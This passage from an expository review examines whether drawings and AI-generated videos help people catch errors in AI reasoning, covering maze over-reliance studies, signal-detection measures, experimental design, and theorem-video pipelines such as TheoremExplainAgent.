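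| Unjustified lemma | Using a general rule without proving it | No, and a well-chosen case may seem to confirm it |

Whether a drawing exposes an error of size depends heavily on how it is drawn. If someone draws a triangle to scale with sides of 5, 12 and 16 cm, the angle that should be 90° opens to about 136°, which is hard to miss. With a third side of 13.2 cm, the angle would be about 92.5°, and few people would notice the error. In a rough sketch with the lengths written on as labels, even a side of 16 cm would look normal, and the viewer would have to do the arithmetic to find the error.

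A false premise is also hard to see, because the drawing repeats it. If the model wrongly assumes a right angle, a program that draws its reasoning will draw a right angle, and every later step will fit the picture. The drawing will repeat a misquoted length too, but a display can help readers catch it by putting the source beside the copy. Nguyen and colleagues do this without a drawing, using coloured tags to link an answer to the question.

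Drawings are worst at exposing an unjustified lemma, a general rule that the model relies on without proving it. For example, if straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, two points divide the inside into 2 regions, three into 4, four into 8 and five into 16. A model might state that the number always doubles with each added point, and a drawing with five points would support it. But six points give at most 31 regions. The five-point drawing is accurate but doesn't reveal the mistake, because it shows only one case of a general rule.

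To expose an error, a drawing must also include the part that reveals it. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Explain with Visual Keypoints Like a Real Mentor!*, asked models which extra points, lines or markings would help explain a school geometry or graph problem. The best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the right set from five options 57.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It is an old model now, and newer ones may choose better. If the line that would reveal an error is missing from the picture, the viewer has to imagine it, much as someone reading the text would.

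### Mazes and the cost of checking

Mazes offer a cleaner test of whether the amount of work matters, because an experimenter can draw or write out the same path. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such studies with 731 people online. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one of them and was normally right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list such as "left, left, up, right, down". Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

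Compared with the suggestion alone, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The written path did not help at any size. In medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with the written path than with the highlighted one.

This is about as close as an experiment can get to Larkin and Simon's distinction. Everyone could see the maze, so people given the written path had the same information but had to trace the path themselves to find the wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking and rely on the AI when that effort is too great. Two of their other results support this. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01. And when people could trade pay for help, they gave up about 19 more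 credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one.

Another version was meant to make the error impossible to miss by colouring the path blue from the point where it went through a wall. People who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions, but there were only 15 of them, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. A bigger problem with using this as evidence for pictures is that the path can turn blue only if a program has already located the error, and such a program could simply reject the suggestion. The ordinary highlighted path is better evidence because the viewer still had to find the wall.

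Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions with an AI only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think most explanations don't do this, and that this is why people working with an AI that explains itself rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. For example, knowing which words or pixels influenced a prediction doesn't tell anyone whether the prediction is true.

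In the maze results, the written path was verifiable too, but it made no difference. This suggests that an answer also has to be checkable in practice by a person with limited patience, and a drawing may help with that.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, appears to contradict Vasconcelos and colleagues, since it found that explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Both findings can hold if the kind of explanation matters. Zhang and colleagues used feature-based explanations, which show the information that influenced the prediction. As the title suggests, people can judge such an explanation only if they more or less know the answer already, which is more likely when the decision is easy. They can check a path through a maze without already knowing the answer.

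Some drawn paths are less conclusive. If an AI highlights what it says is the shortest route on a road map, the viewer can confirm that the route exists and add up its length, but has to look at the other roads to find out whether a different route is shorter. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for shortest paths with an AI's help, and partial explanations reduced their over-reliance on it. A complete explanation may save people so much effort that they stop looking for alternatives, so it may help to leave them some of the work.

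### Would a symbolic check do as well?

Most of the errors in this section are easy to catch without a picture. A person can count the turns in the star's code in a minute, and a program could do it at once. Squaring 13 is enough to check the triangle. A few lines of code could test whether a path crosses a wall. If such checks are available, one may fairly ask why anyone should use drawings.

Larkin and Simon's own account partly supports this objection. They point out that a trained logician who reads "A" and "if A then B" may "see" that B follows, much as a chess expert sees an open file. The speed comes from training as well as from the format. Someone who works with chain codes every day might spot nine left turns as fast as anyone else spots an octagon, so drawings may help experts less than they help other people.

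But a symbolic check finds only errors that someone has thought to check for. To count the turns, a person has to know that the turns in a star alternate, while anyone who has seen a star can tell that an octagon isn't one. Even a careful programmer might choose a bad check, such as whether the outline ends where it began. With steps of equal size, both the model's code and the expert's fail that test, so it can't distinguish them.

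When a reliable program can decide the question, people should use it, and a drawing then mainly helps explain what went wrong. False premises, misquoted facts and unjustified lemmas also need a different kind of check, such as a comparison with the source or a formal proof. Drawings look most promising for catching errors of direction, order and size in problems that nobody has written a program to check.

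Plain text is a weak baseline for judging a drawing added to a reasoning trace, because an added line of text could also point to the problem. The maze studies, for example, could have given some people the written path with a note such as "step 31 goes through a wall". None of the five studies included such a group, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of a marked path comes from the picture and how much from the marking.

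## How detection, changed judgement and intuitiveness are measured

Verdicts on reasoning are harder to interpret than verdicts on mazes. Someone may reject a faulty explanation because she found the error, because she disliked the conclusion, or because she rejects most of what she reads. Researchers therefore also record other things, though some have little to do with catching errors.

### Verdicts and false alarms

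Verdict accuracy is the share of explanations that people correctly call faulty or sound. It doesn't show how they reached their verdicts, or whether their mistakes were missed faults or false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who rejects everything detects every error, so a detection rate means little unless false alarms are also counted.

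Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with signal detection theory. It assumes that every explanation makes the viewer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of sound explanations follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of faulty ones follows a second bell curve with the same spread but a higher centre. She says "faulty" whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

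d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty items that people call faulty, and F is the share of sound items they call faulty. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A viewer with a positive c is reluctant to say "faulty", and one with a negative c says it readily.

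Here is an invented example in which people judge the same explanations as text or as video:

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| H (detection) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F (false alarms) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| z(H) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.674 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Detection is 20 points higher with video, but d′ is slightly lower, so the viewers became more suspicious without getting better at telling wrong answers from right ones. If the text readers had been as suspicious as the video viewers, with a c of 0.21, their d′ of 1.03 would have given them 62% detection and 23% false alarms, both better than the video results. Asking them to be stricter might have been enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in AI models acting as judges, some of which rejected more correct answers when those answers came with a more detailed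 account of the work.

More suspicion can still be useful. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one explanation in ten is faulty and a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, these two factors cancel out and the best threshold is c = 0. The invented video moves people towards that value. That shift would help an overseer, but it wouldn't support the claim that video reveals errors people miss in text.

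The formulas fail when someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. This happens often in short tests. A common correction adds half an item to each count and one to each total, so 5 catches out of 5 become 5.5 out of 6. A viewer with a perfect score on five faulty and five sound items then gets a d′ of 2.77. Another common rule replaces 5 out of 5 with 0.9 and 0 out of 5 with 0.1, which gives 2.56. With so few items, the choice of rule alone can change d′ by as much as many real effects do.

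### Why the proportion of faulty items matters

Overall accuracy depends on how many of the items are faulty. The next table uses the detection and false-alarm rates from the invented example and changes only the mix of items.

| Share of items that are faulty | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with video | Accuracy of calling everything faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 73.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 50% |
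| 90% | 45.0% | 61.5% | 90% |

Video does 11.5 points worse when errors are rare and 16.5 points better when they are common, even though viewers behave identically in both cases. Studies differ widely in how common errors are. *Graphionale* (2026), which tested graphs as explanations, included faulty reasoning with 5 of its 15 questions, while about nine in ten of the items that Zhou and colleagues used were faulty.

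Calculating d′ would remove this problem if people behaved the same whatever the mix, but they don't. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because this reminded them how rare the targets were.

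The same thing could easily happen to someone who reads fifty sound explanations in a row, although checking an argument is a different task from looking for a weapon in an X-ray image. That reader may also put in less effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mathematically models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to finish quickly. Her best strategy is to check for longer when she expects more errors, and not to check at all below a certain error rate. People in an experiment full of errors therefore have good reason to check harder than they would at work.

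### Localisation, time and confidence

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured localisation by showing 50 people reasoning traces written by GPT-5 in six text formats. Participants could choose a step, "no error" or "I cannot determine", and those who chose a step then picked the type of error from a list. The traces averaged about four steps, so a reader who suspected an error and picked a step at random would be right about a quarter of the time. Asking for the type of error makes lucky guesses easier to spot, though choosing from a list falls short of a diagnosis.

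Some researchers might report localisation as a share of all faulty items, and others as a share of the errors that people detected. The second measure can make a poor format look better than it is, because viewers who notice only the most glaring errors will probably point to nearly all of those correctly.

The time people take is easy to record but hard to interpret, since a long pause may mean careful checking or confusion. A narrated video also has a fixed running time, so comparing viewing time with reading time partly measures how fast the narrator speaks.

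Eye tracking can at least show what people looked at. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a scheduling tool on 16 nurses and ward managers at a hospital. The tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". When the reasons were present, the share of viewing time that participants spent on the suggestions rose from 18.7% to 23.8%, and the share spent on the plan itself fell from 73.2% to 65.3%. They conclude that people used the reasons as a substitute for checking the plan. That is plausible, although a good reason might also help people see where to look and so save them time.

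Confidence ratings record how sure people feel. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Rollwagen and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and performance among people reading staffing forecasts. Confidence ratings are more informative when researchers compare them between right and wrong verdicts, because a display that raises confidence in both has only reassured people.

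### Changed judgement

A changed judgement is a different verdict on the same content after a second presentation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses "switching rate" for the share of decisions that change with an AI's help, and treats it as a measure of behaviour, separate from whether the change helps. For explanations, a switch from "sound" to "faulty" corrects a mistake if the item is faulty and creates a false alarm if it is sound. The rate is therefore useful only if researchers report it separately for sound and faulty items.

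Changed judgement can also differ from detection. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's assessment, which sometimes contained a planted error. They noticed many of the errors. When a randomly chosen planted error was compared with a randomly chosen correct output, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, and 17% when it was right. *EduPanel* presents this as a gap between recognising an error and acting on it. A simpler reading is that an expert who sees that the AI is wrong has no reason to change her own rating.

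A test of whether a video changes people's judgement needs two groups. One group judges a text, watches a video of the same reasoning and judges again. The other reads the text twice and judges it each time. The second group is needed because some people would change their answers without the video. They have had more time to think, they know the problem better, and being asked again hints that their first answer was wrong. Suppose the video group ends up rejecting 20% of the faulty explanations it had first accepted, and the text group 15%. The video then accounts for only 5 percentage points.

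In *Graphionale*, participants answered each question, saw an explanation and then revised their answer. A revision could therefore reflect either the graph format or simply having an explanation. Random assignment to graph or text helps separate these effects, since the two groups differ only in format.

Some researchers skip the first judgement and give each group one format. Park and colleagues went further and showed each participant a single explanation, so nothing seen earlier could affect the answer. People differ a lot in skill, so this design needs large groups to average out the differences. Researchers also have to infer changes of mind from group averages, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. If 40% of people choose the right answer without advice and 55% do with correct advice, the 15-point rise implies that the advice changed the minds of a quarter of the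 60% who would otherwise have been wrong. This method misses changes in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

A counterbalanced design needs fewer people because everyone uses both formats. Half start with text and half with video, and each problem appears as text for some people and as video for others. Practice and tiredness then affect both formats about equally. But what people learn from one format can still affect how they use the other. Someone who has just watched a video about a sign error may look for sign errors in the next text.

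In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had 128 people rate seven pictures of how AI models reach their predictions, once with added text and once without, in random order. The order affected how much the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding. Their design couldn't isolate carry-over from one condition to the other, so they also analysed the first half of the session separately.

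Rollwagen and colleagues randomised the order of two forecast displays but always showed a third one last. Average confidence was 3.94 out of 7 with one of the first two, which showed the forecast's uncertainty, and 4.44 with the third, which added the forecast's past performance. The difference was not significant, and practice could also explain it. One participant reported already feeling a little more confident "by the third time".

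### Ratings of intuitiveness, understanding and trust

Some questions measure only what people intend to do, which they may not carry out. For example, Lim and colleagues asked, "Would you verify this reasoning before using it?", with answers from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). A low willingness to verify is also ambiguous, because a reader who has just checked every step has little left to verify. Watching people check is better but still not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who missed defects had often run generic checks that could not have revealed them, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

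Perceived intuitiveness is a viewer's rating of how easily they grasp an explanation. Researchers usually measure it with statements or questions that people answer on a five-point scale. Lim and colleagues asked how easy the reasoning was to understand. *AInimation* (2026) compares animated with instant transitions from a user's prompt to the AI's response. People rated the statement "Verifying interpretation was easy" one point higher with animation, which is good evidence about how the display felt to use but doesn't show that they verified anything correctly.

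*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such ratings predict performance. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave its answer and explained it with either photographs of four meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the main group, 65 people used both kinds of explanation, in counterbalanced order.

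| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient list, but they overcame more of the AI's errors with the photographs. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the two. These results do not show that pictures work better than words, because the photographs and the list also held different information. For example, a photograph of sweet potato fries next to one of churros gives the viewer two foods to compare.

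In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave 183 people a proxy task, a stand-in for the real decision, in which they predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own. Preferences reversed, with 62% choosing the photographs, and the two explanations led to equally accurate predictions. The likely reason is that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. Error-detection studies have the same problem, because asking people whether an output contains an error makes them look for one. The results therefore probably overstate what people would notice unprompted.

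Ratings and performance can diverge because someone who misses an error doesn't know that she missed it, so the miss can't lower her rating. A smooth account of a wrong step may also be very easy to follow without being easy to check. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort plays a part too, since people may have found the ingredient lists tiring to check, relied on the AI instead, and taken the demanding explanation as a sign of competence.

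Ratings sometimes match performance, though. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, people rated ordinary step-by-step reasoning the easiest to understand, and they located 95.5% of its errors, the best result of the six formats. Their overall preference matched performance less well. The format they liked best, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%, compared with 7.7% for ordinary steps. Each participant checked each format only once, so a handful of answers account for this gap.

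Truss and colleagues relied on ratings and did not test whether participants understood the pictures or could spot a bad prediction. Adding text written by GPT-5.6 Sol to the pictures raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both effects were statistically clear, and people who reported a larger gain in understanding tended to report a larger gain in trust too. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved understanding or created an illusion of it.

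In the case of a circuit-board inspection system, the added text included, along with an explanation, a result from an earlier study in which such pictures had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This result gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them read the picture. Perceived understanding rose most in this case, and trust also rose strongly.

Participants in the nurse-scheduling study spoke favourably about the explanations, but their behaviour and ratings showed no clear benefit. Of the 49 remarks about explanations in the interviews and think-aloud sessions, 32 were positive and only 4 were negative. On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and rated their confidence 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without. Questionnaires on trust and user experience also showed no significant difference.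 With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and a few people never noticed the reasons. The study also counted how many suggestions people accepted without scoring whether each one was good, so even a clear rise in acceptance would not have shown better judgement.

### A minimum design

A fairly small experiment could test whether a video reveals errors that people miss in text:

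1. Write a sound and a faulty explanation for each of 20 problems, with one known error in each faulty version. Make a video of every explanation that uses the same wording as narration, and check that the drawing neither corrects the error nor adds another.
2. Give each person ten sound and ten faulty explanations. Rotate the versions so that every problem is sound for half the people and faulty for the other half. Don't reveal the proportion or tell people whether they were right.
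3. Have everyone read each text, give a verdict, point to any faulty step, say what is wrong with it and rate their confidence.
4. Randomly assign half the people to watch the videos and half to read the texts again, with as much time as the videos take. Ask both groups the same questions as before.
5. Ask for ratings of intuitiveness and trust only after the last verdict, so that they can't influence the verdicts.

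The main result would be the difference in d′ between the two groups at the second judgement. Researchers should also report how many missed errors each group then caught and how many sound explanations it newly rejected. If people's true d′ varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the study would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. Ku and colleagues' video experiment had only 15 people. To learn whether the result holds when errors are rare, researchers would have to repeat the test with longer sets in which perhaps one explanation in twenty is faulty.

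## Turning written reasoning into video, and the experiment that tested it

The experiment with 15 people is the main evidence that video reveals errors people miss in text. Most participants rejected a flawed explanation on video after accepting it as text. Ku and colleagues ran the experiment as part of their work on TheoremExplainAgent, a system that makes narrated videos about theorems. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how such systems work, because turning reasoning into pictures can add or remove errors.

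### From a theorem to a narrated video

TheoremExplainAgent starts from a theorem's name and a short description of it. It uses two AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps. A planner decides what the video will show, and a coder writes the programs that draw it.

1. The planner splits the explanation into scenes and gives each one a title, a purpose, a description and a rough layout.
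2. It turns each scene into a storyboard of shapes, movements and transitions, and writes the narration.
3. The coder writes a Python program for each scene with the Manim animation library. The program defines every shape, label and equation and times their movements.
4. A text-to-speech service reads out the narration, and the computer runs the programs to produce the video.
5. If a program crashes, the coder reads the error message and writes a new version, up to five times. After that, the system gives up on the video.

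For the Pythagorean theorem, the plan might have a scene that draws a right triangle, another that builds a square on each side, and a third that moves pieces of the two smaller squares until they fill the large one.

The repair step runs only when a program crashes, so it doesn't correct a program that runs but draws an arrow backwards. Most of the failed videos failed because the coder had used Manim functions that don't exist. The others failed because of badly formatted equations or ordinary programming mistakes.

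The system's planner also writes a new explanation of the theorem it receives, rather than translating a text that someone has already read, so a flaw in that text may not appear in the video.

Ku and colleagues argue that having a model compose a video makes its errors more apparent than a multiple-choice test does. A model can pass the test by picking up on superficial cues, they say, but to draw a theorem it has to spell out the structure and the procedure. This is a good argument against multiple-choice tests but a weaker one against written explanations, since a written proof has to spell out its steps too. Drawing does force some extra choices, but the coder may be making them.

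### What the 2025 tests measured

Ku and colleagues tested the system on 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science, with 80 each at the high school, undergraduate and graduate levels. They tested it with four models, using the same model for planning and coding in each test. All four are now old, so their completion rates are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Videos completed |
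|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 14.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2.1% |

Models made videos of up to ten minutes when the work was divided between a planner and a coder, compared with clips of no more than about 20 seconds without that division. A full video by o3-mini took about 28 minutes to generate and cost $1.16.

A video counts as completed if the programs produced it, regardless of quality. Eighteen people ranked videos on three topics without knowing which model had made them. They ranked Gemini's first for clarity 70.6% of the time and o3-mini's first 20.6% of the time, although Gemini had completed only about one video in seven.

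Ku and colleagues had AI models grade the quality of each video on five dimensions. They checked these grades against ratings from 12 science and technology students, who scored 40 of the videos as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same dimensions. The third column below shows how closely the AI's ranking of the videos matched the students', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how well the students agreed with one another, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

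| Dimension | What the AI grader received | Match with students | Agreement among students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and depth | Transcript of the narration | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Logical flow | Transcript of the narration | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Visual relevance | Still frames | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Element layout | Still frames | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Visual consistency | Short pieces of video | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The match is worst for accuracy and logical flow, the two dimensions that matter most for reasoning errors. With 40 videos, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Ku and colleagues suggest that language models give lower scores for an informal flow that people tolerate, and that people may struggle to evaluate long stretches of speech in detail. The students agreed with each other more on these two dimensions than on the visual ones, so their disagreement can't be the main reason for the mismatch.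 The coarse three-point scale may have lowered all the figures somewhat.

The grader also judged accuracy from the transcript alone, so a video with correct narration over a wrong drawing could get full marks for accuracy. The graders of the still frames mainly checked that the pictures fitted the topic. o3-mini's videos and ten human-made YouTube videos both averaged 0.77 overall. These scores are weak evidence of whether the explanations in either group were right.

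Ku and colleagues also showed two of the videos, on easy computer science topics, to 15 students and 8 teachers, who rated their clarity at 4.13 and 4.35 out of 5. But only 13% would recommend the first video for classroom use as it was, and 35% would recommend the second. Most of the others wanted better content first.

### Newer systems

Later systems finish more of their videos and inspect the pictures before releasing them. *Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) adds a third agent, a critic that watches the finished scenes. Models are poor at specifying how far to move a misplaced object, so the system divides the screen into a six-by-six grid and records which object occupies which position. The critic looks for overlapping objects, text hidden behind an animation, and large empty areas. When a program crashes, the coder first tries to fix the faulty line, then the block around it,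 and rewrites the whole section only if both fail.

*PhysicsSolutionAgent* (Thole, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a physics problem instead of a theorem. A model first writes a step-by-step solution, which every later stage treats as correct. A model that can read images then reviews three screenshots from each scene in the first version of the video and suggests layout changes in a single round. With GPT-5 mini, the system completed all 32 test videos, which AI graders scored about 3.8 out of 5 on average.

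The most recent of the three systems comes from *ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026), which trained a small model, with four billion parameters, to write, review and revise animation programs. The training data consisted of 24,034 animations, each stored with the failed versions, criticisms and corrections that led to it. When the model served as the coder in TheoremExplainAgent, it completed 53 of 239 theorem videos before this training and all 239 afterwards, using the same lecture plans.

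These systems check appearance much more closely than content. In ManimCode, the reviewing model looks at eight frames and scores the animation on fit to the request, completeness, visual clarity and motion quality, but not on correctness. A separate AI judge, which takes no part in making the video, includes correctness as only one of several criteria it averages. The judge is also unreliable at comparing two videos when its scores for them are close. In a test with 98 pairs of videos, one human annotator agreed with the judge on 79% of decided pairs when the judge's scores were at least half a point apart, but on only 29% when they were less than a quarter of a point apart.

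Thole and colleagues grade the correctness of the written solution, but it makes up 5% of the overall score, while visual quality makes up 60%. Lowering the correctness mark from perfect to zero would by itself take only 0.25 points off a score out of 5, so a video with a wrong answer and a tidy layout could still score well.

Chen and colleagues measure whether viewers learn from the video, which is closer to measuring its content. They divided 40 volunteers, mostly middle school students, into five groups. Each group watched one type of video on 20 topics and answered five quiz questions on each topic. The group that watched the best generated videos scored 80.3, about the same as the 78.8 scored by the group that watched professional videos about eight times as long from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. This is good evidence that generated videos can teach, but it doesn't show whether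 viewers can tell when a video is wrong. Someone who trusts a clear video and learns from it may well learn its mistakes too.

The volunteers rated layout much lower than the AI judge did, giving the best generated videos 60.2 out of 100 compared with the judge's 90.6. Chen and colleagues explain that people notice even brief overlaps, which video models often miss. People who watch an AI-made video are therefore likely to see flaws that the system's own critic missed, some of which are unrelated to the reasoning.

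Some recent work checks the content of the picture. Liang and Liao mention SGA, which tests a scene's geometry symbolically before the computer draws it, and SimuScene, which verifies a finished physics animation by having a model answer questions about it. Such checks could catch some wrong arrows, but they compare the picture with what it ought to show. An overseer also needs to know whether the picture matches what the original model wrote.

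### Where a wrong arrow can come from

Suppose a video explains the forces on a block sliding down a ramp, and the arrow labelled "friction" appears to point down the slope. It should point up, because friction opposes the sliding. At least four different mistakes could produce this picture.

| Where the mistake is | What happened |
|---|---|
| The reasoning | The model wrote that friction acts down the slope |
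| The plan | The model wrote that friction opposes the motion, but the planner asked for an arrow along the motion |
| The code | The planner asked for an arrow up the slope, but the coder got a sign wrong |
| The layout | The friction arrow points up the slope, but its label has ended up next to the arrow for gravity's pull along the ramp |

The viewer can't tell these four cases apart by watching. She would be right to call the video faulty in all of them, but only the first contains a reasoning error. In the other three, she would be blaming sound reasoning for a mistake introduced elsewhere, which is a false alarm if she has to decide whether to act on the answer.

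Layout mistakes can also look like missing steps. In one of Liang and Liao's examples, the reviser moved a list down to clear a progress bar and pushed part of it off the bottom of the screen. The next revision moved the list back up, where it overlapped the bar again. The system kept the version with the cut-off list because it scored higher. If that list had contained the steps of an argument, a viewer might have thought the model had skipped the last one.

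The pipeline can also correct an error without anyone noticing. In the triangle example from earlier, the model wrote that the third side was 16 cm when it should have been 13 cm. A coder would probably draw the two short sides at a right angle, 5 and 12 units long, and join their ends with a line, which will be 13 units long whatever the model wrote. If the coder also has the program calculate the label from √169, the screen will show 13 and the error will be gone. A coder that builds the triangle from its three stated side lengths would instead draw the badly distorted shape that reveals the error.

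A capable model, like an illustrator who knows the physics, may draw the friction arrow in the usual direction even when the text calls for the opposite. Some systems encourage such corrections. For example, the planner in Code2Video looks up reference images to make its videos more accurate.

This benefits a student, who wants to learn the right physics. It is a serious problem for an overseer, who would be approving the model's reasoning based on a video that shows different reasoning. In an experiment, if a pipeline repairs the planted errors in some of the videos, the researchers will count viewers who correctly call those videos sound as having missed an error.

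PhysicsSolutionAgent comes closest to what an overseer needs, because a written solution exists before the video is planned and she can compare the two. Its instructions require the coder to keep the original content when improving the layout. But they also limit narration to 20 to 40 words per scene and forbid reading the on-screen equations aloud. Much of the calculation therefore appears only as on-screen text, which a viewer has to check just as she would on paper.

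An overseer who can read code can at least trace a suspicious arrow back to the lines that drew it. Chen and colleagues point out that animation code can be inspected because it specifies every position and movement. Their system also keeps a table that links each object on screen to the lines of code that draw it. The table is meant to help the critic fix the layout, but a person could use it to check whether the code points the arrow up or down the slope, then check the plan and the written solution. She would be reading the text again by then, but with a specific step to check.

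For people who don't read code, a simpler option is to have several models draw the same step separately. If three friction arrows point up the slope and one points down, the odd one is probably a drawing error. If all four point down, the error is more likely in the reasoning. This isn't conclusive, because models with similar training may all make the same drawing mistake or silently correct the same error in the reasoning.

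No one knows how often silent repairs happen. Researchers could find out by planting errors in written solutions, running the solutions through a pipeline and counting how many of the errors still appear on screen. So far, published evaluations have mostly measured how often these systems finish a video, how good it looks and how well it teaches.

### The experiment with 15 people

Ku and colleagues claimed in the first version of their paper, in February 2025, that video explanations expose reasoning flaws that text fails to reveal. Their main evidence was the star example, which illustrates diagnosis. They added the human study, which tests detection, in the second version in May 2025. Their project page supports the claim with only the star example.

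In the study, 15 people read a subtly flawed text explanation of a theorem and judged whether the explanation was correct. They then watched a video explanation of the same theorem, with the same flaw, and judged that too. They also rated how intuitive each explanation was.

| | Text, shown first | Video, shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Called the explanation incorrect | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0% to 22% | 32% to 84% |
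| Mean intuitiveness, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The exact binomial intervals, calculated here from the published counts, are wide because the sample was only 15 people. The interval for video runs from 32%, at which about two thirds of viewers would miss the flaw, to 84%, at which video would be one of the most effective checking aids anyone has tested.

A common statistical test for paired verdicts gives p = 0.004 for nine changes in one direction and none in the other. It tests whether people were as likely to change in one direction as in the other. But everyone had started at "correct", so any change had to be to "incorrect", whatever they did between the two judgements. The result supports the conclusion that verdicts shifted between the first judgement and the second, but not that the video caused the shift.

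### Other explanations for the nine changes

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people changed their minds because they took a second look. Ku and colleagues report no group that read the text twice, so we can't tell how many of the nine would have switched anyway. If even three of 15 people in a rereading group had switched to "incorrect", the difference between nine and three would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups).

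Research on how students read proofs suggests that a second look could well matter. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* describes earlier work in which students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument. It also describes an eye-tracking study in which undergraduates looked more at the algebra in a proof than expert mathematicians did, and less at the surrounding words, which often contain the logical claims. TheoremExplainAgent aims for videos of more than five minutes, and a narrator reads the words aloud. If the study's video was at all typical, its viewers probably spent longer on the argument than they had as readers, and heard parts they had skimmed. Asking people to read the text slowly or aloud might have had a similar effect without a video.

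The same work found that some students accepted an argument even though they had noticed a logical flaw in it. Some of the 15 participants may likewise have noticed something odd in the text, given it the benefit of the doubt, and changed their verdict when the second question suggested that there was something to find.

Alternatively, the video may only have made people more suspicious. Ku and colleagues do not report showing participants a correct explanation, so the false-alarm rate and d′ cannot be calculated. If nine of the same 15 people had also rejected a video of a correct explanation, the 60% would reflect suspicion alone.

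Ku and colleagues found that most of their AI-made videos had minor layout problems, such as overlapping text, inconsistent sizes and badly placed objects. A person who has just accepted a neatly written explanation might then call the video version incorrect because its labels overlap, even if they haven't noticed the flaw in the reasoning.

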